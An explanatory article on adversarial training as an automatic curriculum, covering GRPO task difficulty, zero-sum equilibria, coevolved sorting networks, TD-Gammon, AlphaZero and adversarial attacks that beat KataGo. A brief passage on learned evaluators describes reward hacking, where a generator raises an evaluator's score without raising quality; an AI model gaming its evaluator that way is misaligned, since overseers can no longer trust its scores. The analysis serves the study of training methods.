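# Adversarial training of generators and evaluators as an automatic curriculum

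## How competition between two learners produces a curriculum

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods in which two systems learn at the same time and each one's progress makes the other's task harder. For example, a chess program can play against copies of itself, one neural network can draw pictures while another learns to tell them from photographs, or one language model can write answers while a second grades them and both keep learning. The generator produces the outputs, moves or tasks, and the evaluator scores them. These methods are useful because the pair can supply its own sequence of training tasks at a suitable difficulty, called an automatic curriculum, without anyone having to write the tasks.

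Competition produces a curriculum only when both sides learn. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) point out in *MatrixWorld*, a software platform for chase games with a short survey of the field, that some work called "adversarial" trains only one side, against a fixed opponent.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach the most

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number (the reward) for how well it went, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The rule it uses to choose what to do, usually a neural network, is called its policy. A chess policy turns a position into a move, and a language model's policy turns a question into an answer. Nobody shows the system the right choice, so it can learn only by comparing attempts that went well with attempts that went badly, and it needs some of each.

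Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models to reason, compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average reward across a group of attempts. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times, and an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.75, so each correct attempt is 0.25 above the average and each wrong one is 0.75 below it. The algorithm then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the update is zero.

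Write p for the chance that the current policy solves a given task. The variance of the outcome, a standard measure of how much results differ from one attempt to the next, is p(1−p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to about 0.02 when p is 0.98. The chance that a group of G attempts all come out the same is pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ, the chance that all succeed plus the chance that all fail. With eight attempts:

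| Chance of success, p | Variance, p(1−p) | Chance that all eight agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 85% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The table also applies to hard tasks, since a problem the model solves 2% of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 98% of the time. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so wasted. More attempts per problem help but take more computation. By their calculation, a problem the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts to recover 95% of the update that a very large group would give, while one it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

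How quickly updates shrink as tasks become very easy or very hard depends on the algorithm. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a GRPO update scales with the standard deviation of the marks, which is √(k(G−k))/G when k of G attempts succeed. With eight attempts, this is 0.5 for four successes, 0.33 for one or seven, and 0 for none or all. A variant that skips one of GRPO's divisions scales with the variance, the square of this number. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, with an error-free checker, one training step changes the failure rate in proportion to [p(1−p)]^(3/2). By this formula, a step at p = 0.5 changes the failure rate about 45 times as much as a step at p = 0.98. All three formulas are zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and highest when half succeed.

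Engineers act on this by choosing which problems to train on. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discarded every problem that the model solved always or never and kept sampling until the batch was full. Without this filter, the share of always-solved problems grew during training, which left fewer useful problems in each batch. Adding the filter on top of several other changes raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest from 42 to 50. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) went further and trained only on the problems with the highest p(1−p), a quantity it calls learnability. Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, the model matched the ordinary method's best test score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and finished 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher.

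Better-chosen tasks seem to reliably reduce wasted computation, but it is less clear that they produce a better system, because gains in final ability vary. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) used a smaller model's attempts to predict which problems would be moderately difficult for a larger one. Across sixteen runs per method, this cut unanimous groups early in training by 55% but barely changed final accuracy.

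Another problem with the measure is that a success rate near one half shows only that the attempts differ, not that practice would help. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin just came up heads or tails. The model will be right half the time however long it trains, so p(1−p) stays at its maximum even though there is nothing to learn.

### Where new tasks come from

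The oldest way to keep tasks at the right level is to arrange them by hand. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named this practice curriculum learning, by analogy with how children are taught and animals are trained. A designer trains an image classifier on simple shapes before complicated ones, or starts a language model on a small vocabulary and then adds words. The designer has to decide what counts as difficult and when to move on, and Sun and colleagues note that easy-to-hard isn't always the best order.

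Hand-written training questions also run out as a model improves. Foster and colleagues write that "millions of pounds" go into new question sets hard enough for the best models. In a single training run on about 8,000 grade-school problems, their method began to have trouble finding questions still in the useful range as the model neared 95% accuracy on its training questions, and they had to double the pool it searched.

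Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call this bottleneck the "problem problem": a learner can become only as capable as its environments require, and building environments is slow work, much like designing video games. They illustrate it with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner that finds it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns the same board and stones into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

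The extra difficulty comes entirely from the opponent. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does relative to others, and a curriculum as a sequence of challenges. When the first player changes strategy, the second player's best reply changes, giving it something new to learn. Once the second player has learned that reply, the first player's strategy works less well. Leibo and colleagues call the result an autocurriculum, in which the learners' own adaptation generates each new challenge.

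In self-play, a system trains against current or past copies of itself, so its partner is, in their words, "neither too strong nor too weak". A player that meets its equal in a game without draws wins about half the time, so p in the table above stays near 0.5 however good the player becomes. The games therefore remain useful for learning without anyone measuring difficulty. Competition produces a curriculum in this way only as long as the two sides stay close in skill.

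An arms race can end in four ways, according to a list that Richard Dawkins and John Krebs drew up for biology in 1979 and that Sun and colleagues repeat: one side drives the other to extinction, one side reaches its own optimum first, the two settle into an equilibrium, or they go round in a cycle. People who train systems in pairs call two of these outcomes disengagement and cycling. In disengagement, one player wins or loses so completely that neither learns anything more, which is the p = 0 or p = 1 row of the table. In cycling, the players repeat the same strategies without overall progress. Leibo and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a population that learns rock meets one that learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and each strategy is new only because the players have forgotten it. The usual remedy is to keep playing against a varied set of past opponents.

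A new challenge therefore isn't necessarily a harder one. The environment also limits which strategies can emerge. Players in a chase game without tools will never invent tool use, whereas OpenAI's hide-and-seek players, which could move boxes and ramps, went through six phases of strategy and counter-strategy. Leibo and colleagues list as an open question whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the problem problem, and their tentative answer is "Perhaps not".

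### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

Game theory gives an exact account of where such a contest might stop. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, open with a small one. A Hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right. A Chooser picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. The table gives the Chooser's winnings:

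| | Hider: one coin, left hand | Hider: two coins, right hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser picks left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Chooser picks right** | 0 | 2 |

If each player only responds to the other's last move, they can chase each other forever. The Hider uses the left hand, so the Chooser learns to pick left. The Hider then switches to the right hand, the Chooser follows, and the Hider goes back to the left. This pattern, called cycling, repeats without end, and the players keep learning without getting any better.

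The way out is to mix moves at random. If the Hider uses the left hand two times in three, the Chooser wins 2/3 of a coin on average by picking left (1 × 2/3) and the same by picking right (2 × 1/3). No choice of hand does better. If the Chooser picks left two times in three, the same arithmetic guarantees the Chooser at least 2/3 whatever the Hider does. Each player has made the worst case as good as it can be, which is what minimax reasoning means, and the two worst cases meet at the same number. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always do in a finite two-player zero-sum game. With x and y for the players' mixtures of moves and A for the payoff table, the theorem reads:

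maxₓ minᵧ xᵀAy = V = minᵧ maxₓ xᵀAy

V is the value of the game, which is 2/3 here. The pair of strategies that achieves it is an equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

The theorem guarantees that this equilibrium exists, but not that two learners who keep adjusting to each other will reach it, as the chase between the hands shows. If they do reach it, the curriculum ends. Whether that matters depends on the game. In Pick-a-Hand, the equilibrium is just a weighted coin toss, but chess and Go have so many possible strategies that self-play seems able to keep finding new ideas on the way to equilibrium, as Leibo and colleagues observe.

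### Who plays whom

In self-play on chess or Go, both sides learn the same skill and stay evenly matched automatically. Other pairings give the two learners different tasks, so something else has to keep them evenly matched.

A task setter is a generator that produces problems or environments for another system, the solver. If the designer rewards the setter only for the solver's failures, the setter does best by setting impossible tasks, from which the solver learns nothing. The designer therefore has to reward the setter for tasks the solver can complete some of the time. But that reward also favors guessing games, such as predicting a coin flip, which the solver sometimes wins by chance without learning anything.

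When a generator is trained against an evaluator, the evaluator's score is the generator's reward. A chess player that blunders loses the game and learns from it, but an evaluator that overrates long answers trains the generator to write long answers, and the damage grows as the generator learns more thoroughly. Raising the evaluator's score without raising the quality it is meant to measure is called reward hacking. Retraining the evaluator on the generator's latest outputs may close the gap between score and quality, but only if the evaluator also gets information about which of those outputs were good.

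### What decides right and wrong

An outside check settles what is right and wrong, and neither player can change it. It can be a fixed rule, such as checkmate in chess or a program that verifies each line of a formal proof. *DAPO* also used a rule, scoring an answer 1 if it matched the known solution and −1 otherwise, because learned evaluators usually suffer from reward hacking. To keep the checker from misreading complicated expressions, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. Maths contest problems can be adapted in this way, but no comparable rule exists for judging whether a reply is considerate or an essay is good.

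When there is no rule for judging outputs, there may be real samples to compare them with. A discriminator is an evaluator that learns to tell real samples from generated ones. Its check is a collection of real samples, such as photographs or recordings of people driving. The collection shows what outputs should resemble, but not which of two convincing outputs is better.

Human labels come from people comparing outputs. A reward model is an evaluator that learns to predict these judgements, and it then scores far more outputs than people could read. But the labels cover only the outputs people looked at, and the policy goes on to produce others they haven't seen.

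Last, the loop may have no outside signal, so the evaluator learns only from its own verdicts or those of another model. The generator can then drift towards outputs the evaluator scores highly, while the evaluator drifts towards giving high scores to whatever the generator produces. Scores rise whether or not the outputs improve, so no measurement taken inside the loop would distinguish this drift from progress.

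The next ten cases are ordered roughly from contests under a fixed rule to judges that retrain without new human labels. No fixed rule determines what people prefer, so the later cases are the most relevant to whether adversarial training can teach those preferences.

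## Sorting networks evolved against changing test cases (1990)

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, W. Daniel Hillis (1990) set two populations against each other: sorting networks, which are procedures for putting lists in order, and lists for them to sort. A network scored well by sorting its lists, and a group of lists scored well when its network failed. The networks were the generator, and the lists acted as the evaluator because a network's score depended on which lists it met. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on contests of this kind, describes Hillis's work as the first successful use of such a contest to solve a problem.

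### What a sorting network does

A sorting network compares pairs of positions in a list, in an order fixed in advance. If the larger number of a pair comes first, the two numbers swap places, and otherwise they stay where they are. Five comparisons are enough to sort any list of four numbers, and no network can do it with fewer. Cartlidge works through the list 4, 9, 8, 2:

| Step | Positions compared | List afterwards |
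|---|---|---|
| 1 | second and third | 4, 8, 9, 2 |
| 2 | first and fourth | 2, 8, 9, 4 |
| 3 | first and second, third and fourth | 2, 8, 4, 9 |
| 4 | second and third | 2, 4, 8, 9 |

Without step 4, the network would still sort 14 of the 16 possible lists of four zeros and ones, failing only on 0110 and 1001. Testing it with a list picked at random from the 16 would expose the flaw only one time in eight, but testing it with either of those two lists always would.

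To prove that a network sorts 16 numbers correctly, it isn't necessary to test all of their roughly 21 trillion possible orders, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. If a network leaves a larger number ahead of a smaller one, it makes the same mistake when the larger number and every number greater than it are replaced with 1 and the rest with 0. A full test of a 16-input network therefore takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, lists. That is manageable for one network, but Hillis evolved 65,536 networks at a time for up to 5,000 generations. Testing them all in full would have taken more than four billion sorts per generation.

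Shorter networks make sorting programs faster and circuits simpler, and people had been competing for years to find the shortest one for 16 inputs. In 1962 R. C. Bose and R. J. Nelson found a method that needed 65 comparisons and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others got down to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and M. W. Green reached 60 later that year. Green's network was still the best known in 2018, when Igor S. set out to explain its structure in *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks*. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) gives 53 as the highest lower limit proven by then, so a shorter network had not been ruled out.

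### Evolving the networks alone

Simulated evolution starts with a population of candidate solutions, scores them, discards the worst and builds the next generation by recombining and slightly altering the rest. Hillis encoded each network as a string of numbers, with each pair of numbers naming two of the 16 positions to compare. Every network carried two copies of its string, as animals carry two copies of each chromosome, and each copy had room for 60 comparisons. The network made one comparison where the copies agreed and both where they differed, so it could have anywhere from 60 to 120 comparisons, and evolution could reach a short network by way of a longer one. The score did not reward short networks. But offspring could lose a comparison that a parent carried in only one copy, so successful networks tended to carry the important comparisons in both copies, which made them short.

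Most of the best hand-made networks begin with the same 32 comparisons, so Hillis gave these to every network and chose the rest at random. A network's score was the percentage of a random sample of lists that it sorted correctly, which gave partial credit to networks that nearly worked. The better-scoring half of the population reproduced. Each network had a place on a grid whose opposite edges were joined. Networks mated with others nearby and their offspring replaced them, which let different designs develop in different regions.

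The best network from this procedure had 65 comparisons, no better than Bose and Nelson's from 1962. Hillis identified two problems. Early in a run, one design (or a few equally good ones) spread across the grid, and after that the networks had trouble improving without first getting worse. Most of the tests also stopped being useful after the first few generations. Nearly every surviving network passed nearly every test, so success rates were close to p = 1 and the results gave little information about which networks were better.

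### Evolving the tests as well

Hillis's solution was to evolve the tests too. Each member of the second population was a group of 10 to 20 lists that shared a grid position with one network. The group's score was the number of its lists that the network failed to sort. Groups that exposed flaws reproduced with mutation and recombination, as the networks did. Hillis called the networks hosts and the groups of lists parasites.

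The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's:

| 16-input network | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, by hand, 1962 | 65 |
| Green, by hand, 1969 | 60 |
| Evolved against random tests | 65 |
| Evolved against evolving tests | 61 |

Hillis gave two reasons for the improvement. The first was that populations no longer settled on a poor solution. Once a flawed design became common, any group of lists that exposed its flaw scored well all over the grid and multiplied, so the design lost its advantage. Hillis compared this to waves of epidemic and immunity. Runs without evolving tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with them showed no sign of getting stuck after tens of thousands.

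The other reason was that testing focused mostly on lists that some networks still failed to sort, because lists that every network could sort scored nothing and died out. Each generation then needed only a few tests per network, which took less computation and made longer runs practical.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from having an opponent. Hillis reported the best network from each method, but not the number of runs or how much their results varied. He also tried changing the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but described only the evolving version in detail because it gave the most interesting results. Tests that changed without evolving might have produced part of the gain.

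### When one side wins everything

A contest like this can also suffer from disengagement. Once no network can sort any of the parasites' lists, all networks are equally likely to reproduce. Both populations then change at random and usually get worse, until a network happens to sort one of the lists again.

Cartlidge explains how ordinary scoring leads to disengagement. When most parasites beat every host, the few that sometimes lose are the only ones that show which hosts are better. But those few have the lowest scores, so they leave the fewest offspring, and the next generation of parasites is even worse at telling hosts apart. The risk is greatest when one side has the easier job. Early on, it is much easier to find a list that defeats a poor network than to find a good network. Later, the networks can gain the advantage. If they learn to sort every list, all lists score the same, the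 lists drift towards easy ones, and the networks can develop flaws again.

Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated disengagement in a much simpler game in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003). Each player was a string of 100 digits, all zeros at the start, and the string with more ones won a contest. There were 25 hosts and 25 parasites, and each player met five random opponents per generation. To give the parasites an advantage, the experimenters made 75% of parasite mutations produce a one, against 50% of host mutations. In a typical run the two sides improved together for about 150 generations, disengaged briefly, recovered, and then disengaged again from about generation 250 to 500. While disengaged, they drifted back towards the levels expected from mutation alone, about 75 ones for the parasites and 50 for the hosts.

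Cartlidge's thesis also reports tests of hosts against random opponents that did not evolve. These hosts remained at around 60 ones, while hosts in a contest that stayed engaged reached about 90. In this game, evolving opponents therefore produced much better hosts than random opponents while the contest was engaged, but worse hosts once it disengaged.

### Rewarding parasites for losing sometimes

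In 2002 Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, tried to prevent disengagement by reducing the virulence of parasites. A parasite got its highest score when hosts won 25% of the time, and a lower score when hosts won less often. The idea came from disease. An illness that kills quickly may have little time to spread, whereas a cold leaves people well enough to go out and infect others. Later programs that set tasks for language models use a similar reward for tasks of medium difficulty.

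Their 2003 paper gives a general formula for a parasite's score:

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here x is the parasite's win rate divided by the win rate of the best parasite in that generation, and λ is a target between 0.5 and 1. The score peaks at 1 when x equals λ and falls on both sides.

Suppose the best parasite wins 80% of its contests and another wins 60%. Then x is 1 for the best and 60/80, or 0.75, for the other. With λ at 0.75, the best parasite scores 2/0.75 − 1/0.5625, which is 0.89, and the other scores 2 − 1, which is 1. The parasite that loses more often now has the better chance of reproducing. Lower targets make the difference larger:

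| Target λ | Parasite that wins 80% | Parasite that wins 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ranking) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

In the game of ones, runs with λ = 0.75 from the start stayed engaged throughout. When the experimenters raised the parasites' bias to 90%, runs with ordinary scoring disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged, but runs with λ = 0.75 still stayed engaged. Lowering λ after disengagement had begun made no difference, because if every parasite wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and the formula gives them all the same score whatever λ is.

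Milder opponents also have a drawback, which Cartlidge showed by having a single population play against itself so that the contest could not break down. With λ = 1 the strings averaged 99 ones, with 0.75 they averaged 95, and with 0.5 only 75. A hard opponent produced the best players as long as the two sides stayed engaged, so the best λ is the highest one that avoids disengagement.

Cartlidge and Bullock then returned to Hillis's problem, using networks with 13 inputs and 45 comparisons, the shortest length known at the time. Each parasite was a set of 40 lists. They ran each method 30 times and measured the share of all possible lists that the best network could sort. Reduced virulence helped most when the populations were small, with 25 hosts and 25 parasites, and helped less as the populations grew. This fits the explanation, since all the parasites are more likely to beat all the hosts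 when the populations are small.

Cartlidge later compared evolving tests with random ones, which Hillis had not done. When hosts and parasites met at random, ordinary evolving tests did no better than random tests until the populations reached 100. On a grid like Hillis's, reduced virulence beat ordinary scoring at every population size Cartlidge tried, up to 225. Cartlidge suggests that ordinary scoring does worse on a grid because the same families of hosts and parasites keep meeting, which lets the parasites specialise in their neighbours' weaknesses. Hillis's populations were hundreds of times larger, so these results don't show that disengagement held back the 1990 experiment, and Cartlidge calls them suggestive but "certainly not conclusive".

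Cartlidge and Bullock tested whether keeping the populations varied would bring the same benefit, using a game in which a host had to match either the ones or the zeros in a parasite's string. Under ordinary scoring, hosts cycled between the two. When hosts and parasites were rewarded for beating opponents that few others could beat, the hosts split into two groups of specialists, each helpless against half the challenges. With λ = 0.5, the hosts became generalists that could handle some of both. Variety alone doesn't prevent disengagement either, because a varied set of hosts can still lose every contest.

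The best λ changes during a run as one side gains an advantage. Cartlidge tried adjusting it automatically, raising it when scores were spread out and lowering it when they bunched together. This worked in the game of ones but did no better than a fixed λ on sorting networks. *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (2011) used machine learning to tune the target continuously and reported better results than fixed reduced virulence on sorting networks and mazes.

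### Why sorting is an easy case

A list is sorted if no number is larger than the next, which is easy to check. The parasites determined which lists a network had to sort, but neither population could change the rule for judging the result. A poor set of tests could miss a flaw, but trying all 65,536 lists of zeros and ones would find it.

The check also let Cartlidge and Bullock detect disengagement on the sorting problem. Scores inside a contest are a poor guide to progress, since a steady win rate can mean that both sides are improving or that both are getting worse. Cartlidge and Bullock could measure real progress by trying each network on every possible list. The evolving populations never received this information.

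Exhaustive checking remains practical for networks much larger than Hillis's. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI research agent tried to beat the record of 180 comparisons for sorting 31 inputs. It only matched the record, but a checking program confirmed that its network sorted all 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) lists of zeros and ones.

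## Self-play in backgammon, chess and Go

Board games, like Hillis's sorting problem, have a fixed rule for judging the result. But backgammon, chess and Go have far too many positions to test a player on all of them, so designers can judge a program only by how it plays against the opponents they try. In self-play, the program plays against a copy of itself and acts as both generator and evaluator. Each copy produces moves, and the other copy's replies show which were bad.

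Arthur Samuel built an early program of this kind for checkers and described it in 1959. It looked a few moves ahead and scored positions by adding up weighted features, such as how freely each side could move. In self-play it ran as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha kept adjusting its weights to bring its score for a position closer to the score it got by looking further ahead, while Beta's weights stayed fixed during a game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After three losses, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck. Samuel set by hand the value of having more pieces, because otherwise the program could have made its scores agree perfectly by counting something that never changes, such as the squares on the board. After 28 games the program played better than an average person, although bad moves by an opponent often disrupted its learning until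 Samuel changed how it updated its weights. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much stronger version still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track in opposite directions. A player who lands on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the start. Each turn has 21 possible dice results, with about 20 legal moves for each, so a program can't practically look far ahead and has to judge positions well. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Gerald Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network developed at IBM that learned to judge positions by playing against itself.

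The network takes a position and estimates how likely each side is to win. To choose a move, the program scores every position it could reach and picks the best for the side whose turn it is. After each move, it changes the network's weights, w, by this rule:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the estimate at step t, α is a small number that sets the size of each change, and ∇Yₖ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the estimate for position k. The rule is called temporal-difference learning because it uses the difference between two successive estimates. Suppose White's estimated chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.5 after a move. The first estimate was probably too high, so the update lowers it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. With λ at 0.5, the position one step earlier gets half the correction and the one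 before that gets a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁, so the estimates depend on who won and not only on one another.

The network started with random weights, so its first moves were random. Games between people usually last 50 to 60 moves, but these early games could last thousands. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own. The best network that received only the raw board position trained on 200,000 games and played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and won a computer championship in 1989. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the network's inputs, and it played better than every earlier program. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games, according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, which is also the source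 for the 1998 match result below.

| Matches against leading human players | Games | Points lost by TD-Gammon | Average loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, 1991 | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| Version 2.0, 1992 | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| Version 2.1, by 1995 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Match with the world champion, 1998 | 100 | 8 | 0.08 |

These are small samples for a game with so much luck, but experts who studied the program's moves also rated it highly. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top players, considered its judgement of complicated positions far better than his own, though its technique in some simple endings was worse. For 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by leaving a checker exposed to try to build a strong point. TD-Gammon's analysis rated a different move higher, and tournament players switched to it.

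### How much the game helped

Self-play had a poor record before TD-Gammon, and Tesauro thought backgammon's dice helped explain why TD-Gammon succeeded. Dice force the program into a wide range of positions, including ones it would never choose. Without them, a program playing itself might see only a narrow part of the game and develop, in Tesauro's words, "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Dice also help games between random players end, so the program always receives a result to learn from.

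Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much the learning algorithm mattered by replacing it with a much simpler one. They started with a champion network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, added random noise to the weights to make a challenger, and played the two against each other. Each pair of games used the same dice rolls with the players' positions reversed, which cancelled some of the luck. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds of this procedure, called hill-climbing, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best network won 45%.

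The method worked only when the number of wins required of a challenger rose at the right time. In the first run, Pollack and Blair raised it at two fixed points. Only one of ten more runs on the same schedule produced a competitive player, because the requirement rose before challengers were winning often enough. When Pollack and Blair instead raised it only after more than 15% of challengers had succeeded, all ten runs produced competitive players.

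They also trained networks against three fixed opponents, taken from different stages of the original run. The network facing the weakest opponent learned quickly until it was winning most of its games, while the one facing the strongest learned slowly until it began to win more often. A network that played against its own current version did better than all three, because its chance of winning stayed near one half. This is direct evidence that networks learn most from evenly matched games.

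Pollack and Blair attributed much of the remaining success of self-play to backgammon itself. As long as the two sides' checkers can still hit each other, the player to move usually has between a 15% and an 85% chance of winning. Even at those limits, the variance p(1−p) is about half its maximum, so the outcome of almost every position is uncertain enough to learn from. In chess, by contrast, an early blunder can leave a player in a hopeless position. Self-play in other games can also settle into what Pollack and Blair call a mediocre stable state, in which the two copies always play for a draw or take turns losing, and neither exposes the other's weaknesses. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep either side from restricting play to a narrow set of positions.

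Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, disputed the conclusion that temporal-difference learning was inessential. He tested a temporal-difference network of the same size against Pubeval, and it won nearly 56% of 10,000 games. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. His own attempt at hill-climbing reached 41%, and the small weights it produced suggested that the network had learned only to give each feature a fixed value, regardless of what else was on the board. The choice of algorithm therefore greatly affected how well the network finally played, even though a very crude algorithm could learn from self-play. The role of the dice is harder to measure because neither side ran the same learner on a version of the game without dice.

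### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Chess and Go have no dice, and Go resisted programmers longer than chess did. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo learned partly from databases of human games, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, but its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Training repeats four steps:

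1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried. The share of the search spent on each move gives a second set of move probabilities, π.
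3. The program chooses moves from π for both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training brings p closer to π and v closer to z, and the updated network plays the next games.

The search follows each move some way into the game, so its move probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's initial predictions. Once the network has learned to predict π, the next search starts from better predictions and finds better moves.

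The fourth step adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the result. If the network predicts 0.2 and the player wins, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. If there are two legal moves, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5 while the search gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network also gives 0.8 and 0.2. The last term discourages large weights, and c sets how strongly.

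AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only if it won at least 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. It also added random noise to the move probabilities so that self-play would include moves it would otherwise leave out. Tesauro had predicted that games without dice would need a source of variety like this.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games and 64 training the network. AlphaZero passed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours, and the shogi champion Elmo in less than two. In Go, it passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight hours. The fully trained networks then played 100 games against each opponent, with one minute per move:

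| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | none | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero made up for its much smaller search by concentrating on the most promising moves. During training it also discovered the 12 openings that people play most often, so self-play had evidently covered much of what strong human players do.

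### How weak players beat KataGo

Self-play had not covered everything that a weak player might do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by much the same method as AlphaZero, and with a modest amount of search it is far stronger than any person.

The attacking program, called an adversary, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because only the adversary was learning, Wang and colleagues had to set the curriculum by hand. They began with an early version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they made KataGo stronger, first by moving to later versions and then by giving it more search.

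A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by reaching positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched program.

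A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary instead builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, and sometimes until the last move.

More search helped KataGo only a little. The table counts search in visits, roughly the number of continuations examined before each move:

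| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits itself. At ten million, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Yet ordinary club players easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. These results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, and some researchers had expected such loops to become rare among strong Go players. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a head start of nine stones. A professional given that head start would normally be almost certain to win.

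Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without retraining, the adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, and people have also beaten both with the attack. Wang and colleagues cite separate work in which an attacker trained against a private copy of AlphaZero beat it in 65% of games at 800 visits.

### Training against the attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

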